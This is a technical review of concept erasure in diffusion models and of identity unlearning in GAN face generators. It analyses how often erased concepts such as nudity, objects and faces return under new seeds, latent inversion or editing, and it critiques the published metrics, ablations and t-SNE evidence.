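Komaei Koma and colleagues repeated the count with a second classifier, NudeNet. They also asked five students to label 2,000 images per method, from 100 prompts with 20 seeds each. The table gives the share of images judged to show nudity.

| Method | NudeNet | Open-NSFW2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.5% | 85.2% | 90.0% |
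| UCE | 17.2% | 33.5% | 49.7% |
| EAP | 9.9% | 28.6% | 37.0% |
| RECELER | 6.3% | 17.3% | 33.0% |
| ACE | 5.7% | 12.3% | 24.6% |
| ESD | 5.3% | 12.8% | 24.0% |

The human judgements and the automatic results give nearly the same ranking, and the paper describes them as closely aligned, but their failure rates differ widely. ESD fails on one image in 19 according to NudeNet and on one in four according to people. The people saw images from a smaller set of prompts, which could explain some of the gap, though their rate for the original model was only five percentage points above Open-NSFW2's.

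The classifiers thus seem to miss more nudity in pictures from unlearned models than in those from the original, perhaps because the remaining nudity is partial or oddly drawn. If so, ESD's re-emergence rate of 7 per cent is probably too low. Some of the 172 pictures that passed the fixed-seed test may also contain nudity that a person would notice.

### Other models and other concepts

On newer generators, too, the average failure rate differs by only about one percentage point between one seed and twenty. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, ESD failed on 32 of 200 images with one seed and 673 of 4,000 with twenty. Out of the same totals, a method called DUO failed on 60 and 1,245 images on Stable Diffusion 3, and EraseAnything failed on 48 and 1,002 on FLUX.1 [dev], a more recent open model. EraseAnything's result is weak because the unmodified FLUX model produced nudity in only 1,554 of the 4,000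 images. Komaei Koma and colleagues give no re-emergence rates for these models, so the main finding about clean prompts is based on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

That evidence also comes from tests on nudity. In a separate test of ten everyday objects, the same researchers generated 500 images of each erased object with different seeds and used an image classifier to check for the object. The classifier recognised it in an average of 2.6 per cent of images for UCE, 1.2 per cent for ESD, 1.0 per cent for ACE and 0.1 per cent or less for RECELER and EAP, compared with 78.2 per cent for the original model. Erased objects can therefore remain almost entirely absent across hundreds of new seeds. Ren and colleagues suggest that nudity is harder to erase because prompts for it are varied and often indirect, whereas an object has a name that an unlearning method can target.

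Even among objects, some were erased less completely than the averages suggest. Recognisable golf balls still appeared in 8.0 per cent of images after erasure with ACE, and garbage trucks in 14.8 per cent after erasure with UCE. ESD's worst object was the church, at 2.6 per cent, and *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) also shows churches surviving ESD in a grid of images from several seeds.

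*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) is the broadest check with many images per prompt. It covers five methods and 206 concepts, with 30 images per prompt. When the prompt named an object directly, the object still appeared in 10.3 per cent of images after ESD, 17.4 per cent after UCE and 1.4 per cent after MACE. For seven kinds of unsafe content, including self-harm, hate and sexual images, the rates were 19.5, 37.6 and 18.6 per cent. Wei and colleagues ran FMN on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where it made almost no difference in either group. Komaei Koma and colleagues also found that unsafe content is harder to remove than objects and that FMN hardly works. ESD does much worse on objects here than in the test with ten, but the two tests used different objects and classifiers. Wei and colleagues report averages for each group of concepts, so their figures cannot show how often a prompt that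 passed once would fail later.

The added-noise test in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* gives larger numbers, but they need careful interpretation because the test runs several times and keeps only the image that best matches the erased concept. For ESD-x, a version of ESD that changes only the attention layers, a classifier recognised the concept in 30.7 per cent of cases, compared with 3.6 per cent in ordinary generation. Picking the best of several runs accounts for some of this rise. Even without added noise, if ten independent images each had a 3.6 per cent chance of showing the concept, at least one would show it 31 per cent of the time. A fair comparison would give the ordinary sampler the same number of tries.

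Starting noise is only one source of randomness in these experiments. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) finds, for image classifiers, that results can change considerably with the seed used to train the original model, and usually less with the seed of the unlearning run. All the Stable Diffusion 1.4 results start from one publicly released model, so ten runs and 4,000 images can't show how the methods would have done on a model trained the same way from another seed.

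### Maps of the noise

Komaei Koma and colleagues use coloured maps to show the concept as peaks over the space of starting noise. In these maps, unlearning flattens the main peak but leaves others. For one set of maps, they placed 4,000 latent codes on a plane with t-SNE, coloured each by the classifier's score and interpolated between them. The paper concludes that forbidden concepts are highly localised in the noise.

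t-SNE is a program that arranges points on a page so that points close together in the original space tend to stay close. Starting noise gives it little to work with, because any two random codes are about equally far apart. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, study this situation. If all distances are exactly equal, they prove, the arrangement that best satisfies the program's own criterion puts every point in the same place. For random points on a high-dimensional sphere, with a fixed setting for how far the program looks around each point, nearly all of them end up in a tiny ball. Even after one magnifies that ball, most points have a close neighbour that was far away in the original space.

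Their theorem concerns the best possible arrangement in the limit of many dimensions. In practice the program may produce a different one, which is presumably why the published maps are spread out. The spread doesn't make the maps more reliable. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) shows that readers can't infer from such a plot how strongly the data cluster, or in some cases whether they cluster at all. The interpolation then draws smooth slopes between codes about 181 units apart, where nobody generated an image.

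A better projection would not solve the problem, because 4,000 codes are too few for a space of 16,384 dimensions. When there are fewer random points than dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any subset of the points from the rest. Whichever codes fail, the result is therefore equally compatible with one connected region of failures and with thousands of scattered ones. The counts also don't suggest that failures are limited to a small part of the space, since nearly half of all new draws seem to fail for the 28 prompts on which ESD failed with the fixed seed.

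A better test of whether the failures have a pattern would be to train a classifier to tell failing codes from safe ones for a single prompt, using only the noise, and then try it on fresh draws. If it did better than chance, the failures would have some learnable structure in the noise. A poor score could also mean that the classifier had seen too few codes.

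## Starting noise recovered from images of the removed concept

Inverting an image of a removed concept nearly always brings the concept back, while new random seeds do so only some of the time. Inversion also works on models that never learned the concept, so its success is harder to interpret.

### Inverting pictures of six concepts

For *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky and colleagues collected versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which one of nine methods had removed nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes or tench (a freshwater fish). Four of the methods, ESD, FMN, SalUn and UCE, also appear in the tests with new seeds. The other five are EraseDiff, Scissorhands, SPM, AC and AdvUnlearn. The researchers inverted each image of the removed concept through the unlearned model, using its caption as the prompt, and then generated an image from the recovered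 noise.

They measured the match between the two pictures by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / e)

Here e is the root-mean-square error of the pixels on a scale from 0 to 255. A higher PSNR means a closer match, and each increase of 6 decibels (dB) halves the error. At 25 dB, which Rusanovsky and colleagues count as high quality, e is about 14. At 34 dB it is about 5, which is hard to see.

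Reconstructions from every unlearned model averaged more than 27 dB on every concept. Smooth subjects such as nudity scored highest, at about 34 dB, and brushstrokes and brickwork scored lowest. A classifier recognised the concept in all the reconstructed nudity pictures, at least 94 per cent of the churches and parachutes, and 76 to 78 per cent of the tench.

### The likelihood of the recovered noise

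Rusanovsky and colleagues also computed the negative log-likelihood of each recovered code. For random draws, it averages about 23,248, with a standard deviation of √(d/2), or about 91 for d = 16,384. Their worked example uses a model from which EraseDiff had removed nudity. The ordinary pictures are photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The lengths in the last column are derived from the likelihoods.

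| Codes | Mean negative log-likelihood | Standard deviation | Length at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 23,300 | 91 | 128 |
| Recovered from pictures of nudity | 24,400 | 486 | 137 |
| Recovered from ordinary pictures | 24,900 | 335 | 140 |

The two recovered sets of codes resemble each other far more than either resembles random draws. Their means lie about 13 and 18 standard deviations above the mean for fresh noise, and the codes from forbidden pictures are the more typical of the two. We can fairly conclude that codes for forbidden pictures are as likely as those for permitted pictures, but not that a user is likely to draw one.

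To compare whole sets of codes, Rusanovsky and colleagues use the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one distribution has to shift to match another. Their "relative distance" is a ratio:

relative distance = distance(erased set, random draws) / distance(ordinary set, random draws)

A value near 1 means that the two sets of codes are equally far from typical noise. A successful method should give a high value, because images of the removed concept would then need starting noise much farther from typical than other images need. The paper's hypothetical example of a successful model scores 43. The best real result was 2.49, for ESD applied to parachutes.

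Even 2.49 exaggerates the separation, because the published distances appear to be squared. In the imaginary model, the means of the two sets exceed the mean of random draws by 11,200 and 1,700. The ratio of these gaps is 6.6, and squaring it gives the reported score of 43. Without the squaring, 2.49 becomes about 1.6.

The appendix to *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* reports scores for the original model, from which no concept was removed, and these scores are a more serious problem for the measure. The appendix also gives ESD's parachute score as 2.43, slightly below the figure in the main text.

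| Concept | PSNR, ESD | PSNR, original | Relative distance, ESD | Relative distance, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 34.24 | 34.21 | 1.45 | 1.37 |
| Parachute | 32.47 | 32.47 | 2.43 | 2.17 |
| Tench | 31.41 | 31.41 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Garbage truck | 28.93 | 28.97 | 1.86 | 1.98 |
| Church | 28.76 | 28.71 | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| Van Gogh | 27.27 | 27.61 | 1.77 | 1.76 |

Most of ESD's score for parachutes therefore comes from the pictures rather than the unlearning. Low scores are just as hard to interpret, because even the untouched model scores 0.52 for tench, while Rusanovsky and colleagues take values below 1 as a sign that a method suppressed the word but left the concept in the model.

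The columns may be nearly identical because unlearning leaves the model's information about these pictures intact, as the paper argues, or because the test is too insensitive to that information to show a difference. The PSNR for tench, which is 31.40 or 31.41 for the original model and all seven unlearned models, slightly supports the second explanation. Such close agreement suggests that something common to all the models limits the PSNR, probably the VAE's compression of the picture.

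A less accurate inversion method did separate the models slightly. With it, a classifier found nudity in 99 per cent of the original model's reconstructions and 86 per cent of SalUn's. In the tests with new seeds, SalUn damaged image quality more than any other method, so the drop may reflect general damage.

### Existence and probability

How often a picture appears depends on what share of codes produce it, as well as how likely each code is. Suppose codes are single numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the original model turns every code below 0.1 into a picture of a church. After unlearning, only codes below 0.000001 produce a church. Each of those codes is as likely as before, and an inversion program will still find one for any photograph of a church. But the chance of generating a church has fallen from one in ten to one in a million.

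For a deterministic sampler that can run backwards, with the prompt fixed, the exact relation is

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|

where x is the compressed picture and z its code. The first term on the right is the likelihood that Rusanovsky and colleagues measure. The second gives the amount of code space that the model devotes to pictures like x, and unlearning can shrink it drastically without changing the first. Comparing the whole sum before and after unlearning would show how much rarer a particular picture had become. For a network of this size the second term is expensive to compute, though approximations exist.

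Both findings hold for ESD. In the tests with fresh noise, the model generated churches in 2.6 per cent of images after ESD had erased the concept. But for nearly any photograph of a church, inversion recovers a latent code from which the model still generates a church.

### Many codes for one picture

Rusanovsky and colleagues then tested whether a picture can have more than one code. For five pictures of each concept, they repeated the search from different, unrelated photographs and found at least ten distinct codes for every picture. In the example for which they give figures, the codes lay an average of 152 units from the code found by direct inversion, with a standard deviation of only 2.7.

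Codes 152 units apart are not close in any useful sense, since two independent draws lie about 181 units apart. But the codes for one picture do share a component. If they all have the normal length of 128, a distance of 152 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, and two independent codes would almost never be that far from a right angle.

The paper describes them as lying on a sphere around the first code, but the same is nearly true of independent random codes.

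The appendix to *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* extends the search for one picture of a garbage truck, in a model from which ESD had removed garbage trucks. It reports 1,000 codes that reproduce the picture, with the closest two about 135 units apart, assuming the codes have normal lengths. Clearing a neighbourhood of radius 20, or even 100, around the first code would leave all the others untouched.

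Much of this variety probably comes from the VAE decoder, which unlearning does not change. The decoder maps many slightly different compressed arrays to almost the same pixels, so the search can find different arrays for the same picture and then invert each one. When Rusanovsky and colleagues instead sampled arrays close to the VAE encoder's output, the resulting codes were practically identical. The original model also has many codes per picture, at nearly the same distances.

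The reconstructions are worse than with a single code, at about 23 dB for churches and Van Gogh paintings. But here ESD does seem to have had an effect. For Van Gogh, its relative distance is 6.57, compared with 4.89 for the original model. For churches, it is 4.47, compared with 2.94. With five pictures per concept, these differences are suggestive at best.

### Models that never learned the concept

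The main objection to this is that inversion may reproduce almost any picture from almost any model. With very small steps, a deterministic sampler follows a differential equation whose paths never meet, so one can trace any picture back to exactly one code. This argument applies even if the network never trained on pictures of that kind.

In *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model trained only on dog faces. It rebuilt human faces, churches and galaxies from inverted codes, but random codes still produced only dogs. When the researchers added randomness to the denoising steps, the human faces also drifted towards dogs.

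The codes for these foreign pictures had nearly ordinary geometry. In a space of 196,608 dimensions, pairs of church codes lay 610 units apart on average, compared with 607 for pairs of dog codes. But a simple linear classifier could tell the two kinds apart with 99 per cent accuracy on codes it had not seen, and with 97 per cent accuracy for human faces. The codes differed in direction even though their lengths did not distinguish them, so a likelihood that depends only on length misses the difference. This does not prove that the model lacks knowledge of the foreign pictures, because Zhu and colleagues also found that inverted codes keep faint visible traces of the picture, and these might separate two kinds of picture that a model knows equally well.

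A model trained without pictures of churches would thus probably fail a test of whether it had forgotten them. Rusanovsky and colleagues partly anticipate this by defining memory as the ability to generate a picture, whether through training data or generalisation. By that definition, the dog model does remember churches. This is consistent, but it changes what the result means for unlearning, because no amount of retraining without church pictures could guarantee a pass.

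They also directly tested the objection that inversion can reproduce any image, using a model from which the church concept had been erased. They cut a photograph of a church into small patches, shuffled them, and inverted the result. The reconstruction had a PSNR of only 15 dB, compared with 26.3 dB for the intact photograph, which means the average pixel error rose from about 12 to 45. The likelihood was also lower, with the negative log-likelihood rising from 23,050 to 23,890.

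The drop in PSNR shows that inversion has limits, but a jumble of patches is a much harsher test than an ordinary photograph of an unfamiliar subject, which the dog model handled well. The likelihood is less reassuring, because 23,890 is closer to the value for typical noise than the average for ordinary photographs was in the EraseDiff example. When Rusanovsky and colleagues put the regenerated patches back in order, the picture's similarity to the word "church" was only about 10 per cent below the original photograph's, which they call a concern.

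A further test in the appendix began with an image generated from extremely unlikely noise, about 100 times the normal length. Inversion gave this image a code with a negative log-likelihood of about 24,000, well within the range for real photographs, and reproduced the image with a PSNR of 19.6 dB. Of the two measures, only PSNR indicated a problem. The procedure therefore tends to return codes of fairly ordinary likelihood even for images generated from noise that is very unlikely under the prior.

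In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inverted images through an untrained diffusion network with random weights. With an empty prompt, the network still returned images that kept the coarse structure of the target and could look like the concept. They conclude that resemblance alone doesn't show that a model has kept its knowledge of the concept.

Their remedy is to check the whole path between picture and noise. As noise replaces the compressed picture z₀, the expected squared length at timestep t is

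ᾱ_t · ‖z₀‖² + (1 − ᾱ_t) · d

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the paths found by inversion followed this curve reasonably well. On the random network, the codes shrank when they should have grown. Xiang and colleagues therefore penalise paths whose length falls far below the expected value. They report that removed concepts still came back with this penalty, across twelve unlearning methods and four kinds of removal task.

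This check rules out the crudest false positives, but it measures only length. The dog model's church codes had nearly the right geometry, at least at the noisy end of the path, so a trained network that lacks the concept might pass. Testing a copy of Stable Diffusion trained from scratch without, say, any churches would settle the matter. If inversion rebuilt church photographs equally well with that model, the successes on unlearned models would not be evidence that they had retained the concept.

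A less demanding test would disturb the recovered code slightly, or add randomness during denoising, and check whether the picture remains a church. In the dog model, added randomness turned non-dog faces into dogs. Unlearned models seem to behave differently. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, adding noise made erased concepts more recognisable, even if picking the best of several runs inflated the effect. The prompts in those experiments named the concept, so the comparison is loose, but it favours the view that unlearned models keep a good deal of the erased concept.

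### Codes borrowed from the original model

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) include a comparison that avoids part of the objection. They used the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 to make 150 pictures of each of ten everyday subjects, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, and inverted them in two ways. First, they found the codes with the unlearned model itself, as Rusanovsky and colleagues had done. Second, they found the codes with the original model and then gave them to the unlearned one. Because the second method doesn't fit the codes to the unlearned model, the subject should appear only if that model still treats the codes much as the original did.

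The table gives the percentage of images in which an object detector found the removed subject. The last two columns use an empty prompt.

| Method | Ordinary prompt, random noise | Code found with the unlearned model | Code borrowed from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26.5% | 92.9% | 57.3% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 94.9% | 95.2% |
| RECELER | 15.0% | 94.4% | 79.0% |

With ordinary prompts, the detector found the subject in 96.1 per cent of the original model's images, so results around 95 per cent are close to the maximum. UCE reaches that level even with borrowed codes, but ESD does not. This suggests that ESD's training changed how the model responds to these codes even without a prompt. The change could also be general damage, and checking this would require trying borrowed codes for pictures of other subjects.

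With latent codes found on the unlearned model, an empty prompt brought the subject back more than 92 per cent of the time for every method, and the single word "image" did so more than 70 per cent of the time. Naming the subject brought it back less often, though still more than 50 per cent of the time. The name, which makes the subject appear in a normal model, therefore helps to suppress it in an unlearned one.

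*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* offers a distinction that explains this. An unlearning method may block the guidance by which a prompt steers the model towards the concept, or it may reduce the likelihood that the model produces the concept at all, with or without a prompt. The usual way of applying a prompt shows where the two differ. At each denoising step, the sampler combines two noise predictions:

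ε = ε(empty) + w · [ε(prompt) − ε(empty)]

The weight w, which Weng and colleagues set to 7.5 in their experiments, amplifies the prompt's influence. A method that blocks guidance changes the bracketed term. With an empty prompt that term is zero, so the model behaves much as it did before unlearning. A method that reduces likelihood must also change the first term.

UCE's figures suggest that it blocks guidance, which fits its design because it edits only the layers through which the prompt influences the image. ESD seems to do some of both. Xiang and colleagues reached a similar view from their own tests, that current methods often cut the link between words and pictures but leave the visual knowledge in place. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) also uses inversion to compare the traces that different methods leave, and reports that supposedly erased concepts often return with relatively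 little effort.

But inversion alone cannot establish that the likelihood stayed the same, as the example with churches below 0.000001 shows. Testing this would require drawing random samples from both models with an empty prompt and counting how often the subject appears. The number of samples would need to be very large, because an empty prompt rarely produces any particular subject.

Training on more varied prompts can reduce how much of a removed concept some noise-based tests recover. In *Unlearn in Context*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained an existing method, AP, on many natural phrases around the concept's name instead of the name alone. Under a probe that adds noise, a GPT-based score for the remaining concept fell from 39.63 to 14.94. Because their method varies the text rather than the latent code, the drop suggests that part of what such probes recover depends on the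 prompt.

### Renewing part of the noise during generation

Someone who inverts a picture already has it, so getting the same picture back gives them little. The strongest results also require the unlearned model's weights. Recovered codes matter more in image editing. Weng and colleagues point out that editing software routinely inverts a user's photograph and regenerates it with changes. An editing service built on an unlearned model could therefore produce altered versions of content that the model should no longer make.

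Producing entirely new images from recovered codes is harder. Zhu and colleagues did it for subjects their models had never seen, but they discarded about 84 per cent of the candidate codes, partly to avoid images that fell back into the training domain.

Weng and colleagues propose a defence called IRECE, which works while the image is forming and needs no retraining. At one fairly early denoising step, it uses the model's attention maps, which link words to areas of the picture, to find where the forbidden subject is taking shape. It then replaces the latent values there with fresh noise:

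x* = (1 − M) · x + M · ξ

The mask M is 1 in the affected area and 0 elsewhere, x is the partly denoised picture, and ξ is new Gaussian noise. Denoising then continues as usual. Because the mask leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, the model fills the gap to match its surroundings. Airplanes, birds and ships mostly vanished, while cats, dogs and horses were usually replaced by something else.

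In the hardest setting, with an empty prompt and codes found on the unlearned model, IRECE lowered the reproduction rate as follows.

| Method | Without IRECE | With IRECE | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92.9% | 35.1% | 57.8 |
| RECELER | 94.4% | 42.2% | 52.2 |
| UCE | 94.9% | 54.4% | 40.5 |

The paper's abstract describes the reduction as "up to 40%", but the smallest of the three reductions is 40.5 points. The reduced rates are still well above those for ordinary prompts, most of all for UCE, where the reduced rate is 54.4 per cent and the rate for ordinary prompts is 18.5 per cent.

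Fresh noise in one region of a recovered code is often enough to lose the subject, so the reproduction depends on detailed information in that region. One would expect this if the code itself carries much of the picture, as it must in the dog model. It is also compatible with a model that can generate the subject well but has no prompt for it, because such a model could fill the gap with anything plausible.

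IRECE needs the subject's name and an attention map that can locate the subject in the image. The main text of *M-ErasureBench* takes this map from the original model, so an operator would have to keep the model that contains the forbidden content and run it alongside the unlearned one. The algorithm in the appendix instead uses the unlearned model when its weights are available. If that works, the unlearned model can still match the subject's name to the right part of a picture, which suggests it has not fully forgotten the subject. Either way, IRECE protects only a service whose operator controls the software, because anyone who runs the model directly can skip IRECE.

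## Training on the codes around a forgotten one

Unlearning by further training changes the model's weights, so a user can't skip it the way they can skip IRECE. If a person's likeness occupies a whole region of codes, an unlearning method can train on codes from that region as well as on the forgotten code. Seo and colleagues introduced this approach with GUIDE, and both *SUGAR* and Chen and colleagues' LEGATO reuse its sampling rule.

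GUIDE starts from a single photograph of the person to be unlearned. Afterwards, the generator should no longer reproduce that person from that photograph or from others that the unlearning never used. Everyone else's face should stay the same.

### A target beyond the average face

The main experiments use EG3D, a GAN that generates faces that can be viewed from different angles. Like StyleGAN, it has a mapping network from z to w. A StyleGAN2 backbone turns w into tri-plane features, an intermediate 3D representation of the head, and a renderer turns these features into an image from a chosen camera position.

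An existing inversion network called GOAE estimates the photograph's code w, which becomes the forgotten code w_u. GUIDE then trains only the backbone. The mapping network stays fixed, so each z still gives the same code w, and a tester can run any code through the old and new backbones and compare the two pictures.

GUIDE also needs a replacement for the person. The average face, which the generator makes from the mean w̄ of many codes, is the obvious choice. But if the person's code already lies close to w̄, moving to the average changes little. GUIDE therefore continues through the average and out the other side:

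w_t = w̄ − d · (w_u − w̄) / ‖w_u − w̄‖

The target code w_t always lies at distance d from the average, in the direction opposite to the person. Seo and colleagues chose d = 30 after comparing several values. A negative d puts the target on the person's side of the average, where the face still looks like the person. Target pictures tend to be corrupted when d is 50 or more.

### Local, adjacent and global losses

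A frozen copy of the original generator makes a picture from the target code w_t, and the new generator learns to make the same picture from w_u. The local unlearning loss measures how far it still is from doing so:

local(w_u, w_t) = 0.01 · (feature difference) + 1 · (perceptual difference) + 0.1 · (identity difference)

The first term compares the tri-plane features. The perceptual term compares the pictures by how an image-recognition network responds to them, and the identity term does the same with a face-recognition network.

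This loss acts on one code only. To cover its surroundings, the adjacency-aware loss picks two neighbours at each training step. For each one, the program draws random noise, maps it to a code w_r, and steps from the forgotten code towards w_r:

Δ = α · (w_r − w_u) / ‖w_r − w_u‖, with α uniform between 0 and 15

It then shifts both codes by the same Δ. The new generator is trained to produce from w_u + Δ what the original produces from w_t + Δ, and the local loss again measures the difference.

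In a two-dimensional example, the average is at the origin and the forgotten code is at (30, 40), 50 units away. With d = 30, the target is at (−18, −24). If the random code is (30, −10) and the step length is 10, Δ is (0, −10), because the random code is directly below the forgotten one.

| Code | Position | Distance from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten code | (30, 40) | 50 |
| Target | (−18, −24) | 30 |
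| Neighbour of the forgotten code | (30, 30) | 42.4 |
| Neighbour of the target | (−18, −34) | 38.5 |

Applying the same shift to w_u and w_t makes the region around w_u a copy of the region around w_t. The code at (30, 30) might show the same person with a slightly different expression, and the code at (−18, −34) then shows a similarly altered version of the replacement. If all neighbours shared a single target picture, the generator would have to produce the same face across the whole region.

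The published formula for this loss seems to contain a misprint. It renders both pictures from the new generator's features at w_u + Δ, so the pictures would be identical and their perceptual and identity differences would always be zero. The same passage then defines the original generator's features at w_t + Δ, which were evidently meant for one of the two pictures. Chen and colleagues restate the rule with both sets of neighbours written out and pair them as described here.

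The third loss protects other faces. At each step, the program draws two more random codes from the prior and penalises any perceptual difference between the pictures the old and new generators make from them. All three losses have equal weight. Training takes 1,000 steps, or about 20 minutes on one graphics card.

### Which neighbours the rule picks

GUIDE chooses the length of each step uniformly, which favours short steps far more than picking points evenly from a ball would. In a space of 512 dimensions, the size of StyleGAN's w, almost all the volume of a ball lies just under its surface. If GUIDE picked points evenly from a ball of radius 15, the share within 14 units of the centre would be (14/15)⁵¹², or less than one in 10¹⁵. Under its actual rule, 93 per cent of the neighbours lie within 14 units and half lie within 7.5. That is sensible if nearby codes are the most likely to show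 the same person, but the outer part of the region gets little training relative to its volume.

The directions are also far from even, because every step heads towards some other face. One can split the direction into two parts:

w_r − w_u = (w̄ − w_u) + (w_r − w̄)

The first part leads from the person to the average face and is the same at every step. The second part varies, and in many dimensions it is usually nearly perpendicular to the first. So if the person's code and a typical random code are equally far from the average, a step of length 10 moves about 7 units towards the average. A step of the same length in a truly random direction would typically move only 0.4 units towards or away from it.

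The neighbours thus lie mostly on the side of w_u that faces the average. Training rarely includes codes on the far side, which may show the same face with its distinctive features exaggerated. A search for the worst nearby perturbation could reach those codes. The method trains on only 2,000 neighbours in total, two at each of 1,000 steps.

When the shared shift moves a neighbour towards the average, it also moves the neighbour's target away from the average. In the example, the target's distance from the average rose from 30 to 38.5. In the extreme case, where the neighbour moves 15 straight towards the average, the target ends up at a distance of 45, not far from the range where Seo and colleagues found corrupted pictures.

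A radius of 15 is larger for some people than for others, relative to their distance from the average face. The values of d marked on one of the paper's illustrations imply that one source code lies about 10 units from the average and the other about 70. The neighbourhood of the first would contain the average face, while that of the second would reach only about a fifth of the way to it.

The results for randomly generated faces, whose codes lie close to the average according to Seo and colleagues, fit this concern. With the extrapolated target already in place, adding the adjacency-aware loss raised FID, measured between the old and new generators' pictures, from 14.28 to 19.65. Forgetting did not improve, as ID went from 0.12 to 0.14. For photographs from FFHQ, the set of faces on which EG3D trained, adding the loss raised FID only from 12.78 to 13.53. FID probably rose more for the random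 faces because the neighbours of a near-average code include many ordinary faces, which the loss then forces to change.

### How much the neighbours added

To isolate the effect of the neighbours, Seo and colleagues used the plain average face as the target, left out the preservation loss, and varied the maximum step length. They tested on CelebA-HQ, which has several photographs of each person. The table gives each figure with its published spread. ID compares the pictures that the old and new generators make from the same code.

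| Maximum step | ID, source photograph | ID, other photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No neighbours | 0.121 ± 0.060 | 0.275 ± 0.079 |
| 10 | 0.089 ± 0.062 | 0.212 ± 0.076 |
| 15 | 0.088 ± 0.038 | 0.209 ± 0.069 |
| 20 | 0.090 ± 0.054 | 0.211 ± 0.092 |
| 30 | 0.093 ± 0.056 | 0.211 ± 0.065 |

When training includes neighbouring codes, similarity on other photographs falls by about a quarter, from 0.275 to 0.209. This improvement is slightly smaller than the spread, but it could still be quite reliable if the spread mostly reflects differences between people and the drop was similar for each person. The table doesn't give the number of people or the change for each of them.

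The results for radii of 10 and 30 are more puzzling because they differ by at most 0.003. If the loss worked by covering a region around the forgotten code, the size of that region should matter at some point.

Part of the benefit may come from a larger total forgetting loss. The row without neighbours omits the second loss, so the other rows train with roughly twice as much forgetting loss in total. Stronger loss terms can help even when the neighbours stay the same. In the full method, raising the weight on the feature difference from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered similarity on other photographs from 0.269 to 0.174. Seo and colleagues do not report a fair control, which would keep the second loss but set every step to length zero, so that both losses acted on w_u itself.

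Their other ablation adds the parts of GUIDE one at a time, again on CelebA-HQ.

| Version | ID, source photograph | ID, other photographs | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average face as target, local loss only | 0.12 | 0.28 | 9.52 |
| + extrapolated target | 0.02 | 0.15 | 13.02 |
| + adjacency-aware loss | 0.01 | 0.14 | 13.63 |
| + global preservation loss (full GUIDE) | 0.03 | 0.17 | 7.88 |

The choice of target accounts for nearly all of the forgetting here. Moving the target past the average lowers similarity on the other photographs by 0.13, and adding the neighbours lowers it by a further 0.01, with a spread of 0.07 in both rows. The paper describes the second change as a "remarkable improvement", which these results do not support. Adding the preservation loss then nearly halves FID but raises similarity by 0.03, undoing some of the forgetting.

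The table also lacks the most useful comparison, full GUIDE without its neighbours, so it does not show how much neighbourhood training contributes to the finished method. The neighbours might matter more there because they have to counteract the preservation loss, which pulls the generator back towards its old behaviour.

Using more neighbours doesn't clearly help either. Seo and colleagues tried one, two and four per training step in the full method and measured similarities of 0.191, 0.174 and 0.184 on other photographs, with a spread of about 0.08. Chen and colleagues varied the same number in LEGATO and also found little change.

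Chen and colleagues also reran GUIDE with different targets on one person from CelebA-HQ.

| d | ID, other photographs | FID |
|---|---|---|
| −30 | 0.55 | 4.13 |
| 0 (average face) | 0.41 | 5.75 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 6.44 |
| 30 | 0.29 | 7.15 |
| 60 | 0.30 | 8.94 |

Moving the target from the average face to d = 30 lowered similarity by 0.12, close to the effect in the original paper. Moving it further damaged the generator without removing more of the person. A more distant target probably helps because it requires a bigger change to the weights, and that change carries over to the person's other codes, including those not used in training. This person's similarity was still 0.29 at the recommended setting, well above the average of 0.17 that Seo and colleagues report, so an average can hide people whom the method removes less completely.

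GUIDE also works on a two-dimensional generator. With StyleGAN2 and a different inversion network, similarity on the source photograph fell to 0.06 for FFHQ faces and 0.01 for CelebA-HQ faces, compared with 0.14 and 0.05 for the simple baseline. Seo and colleagues report no figures for other photographs, so this experiment tests removal only at the forgotten code, not at the codes around it.

### Other photographs as a test of the neighbourhood

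Training on neighbours assumes that photographs of the same person have nearby codes. The evidence is a t-SNE plot of CelebA-HQ faces, with five photographs per person, in which pictures of the same person appear close together. Like the t-SNE maps of starting noise, this plot is weak evidence of clustering, and it can't show whether their codes are typically 5, 15 or 50 units apart.

If most of the other photographs' codes lie more than 15 units from the forgotten code, the test on those photographs measures how far forgetting spreads beyond the neighbourhood, not how well it works within it. If they lie within 15 units, the test samples only a few natural directions in the neighbourhood. Seo and colleagues had the codes to check this, and could have plotted each photograph's distance from w_u against the remaining similarity with almost no extra computation.

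The test is still valuable because people who want to be removed care about real photographs of themselves, and a handful of these covers changes in lighting, age and expression that random steps might never produce. Its difficulty depends on the choice of photographs, though. *Damnatio Memoriae* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026), which studies forgetting in face-recognition models, counts only pairs of pictures from separate occasions, because two pictures from one recording are nearly identical. The GUIDE experiments don't make this distinction, and any test photograph from the same event as the source would be an easy case.

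An average similarity also doesn't show how many pictures a recognition system would still match. As Öztürk and colleagues explain, such a system matches two pictures when their similarity exceeds a threshold, which its operator sets to give an acceptable rate of false matches. In *PIU*, Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026) measured how similar each CelebA-HQ photograph is to the most similar other photograph in the set. The similarities peaked near 0.8 for pictures of the same person and near 0.25 for lookalikes, with a dip at about 0.4 between them. Their recognition network was different from GUIDE's, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests that with an average of 0.17, most of the pictures no longer match, though a few could still exceed the threshold.

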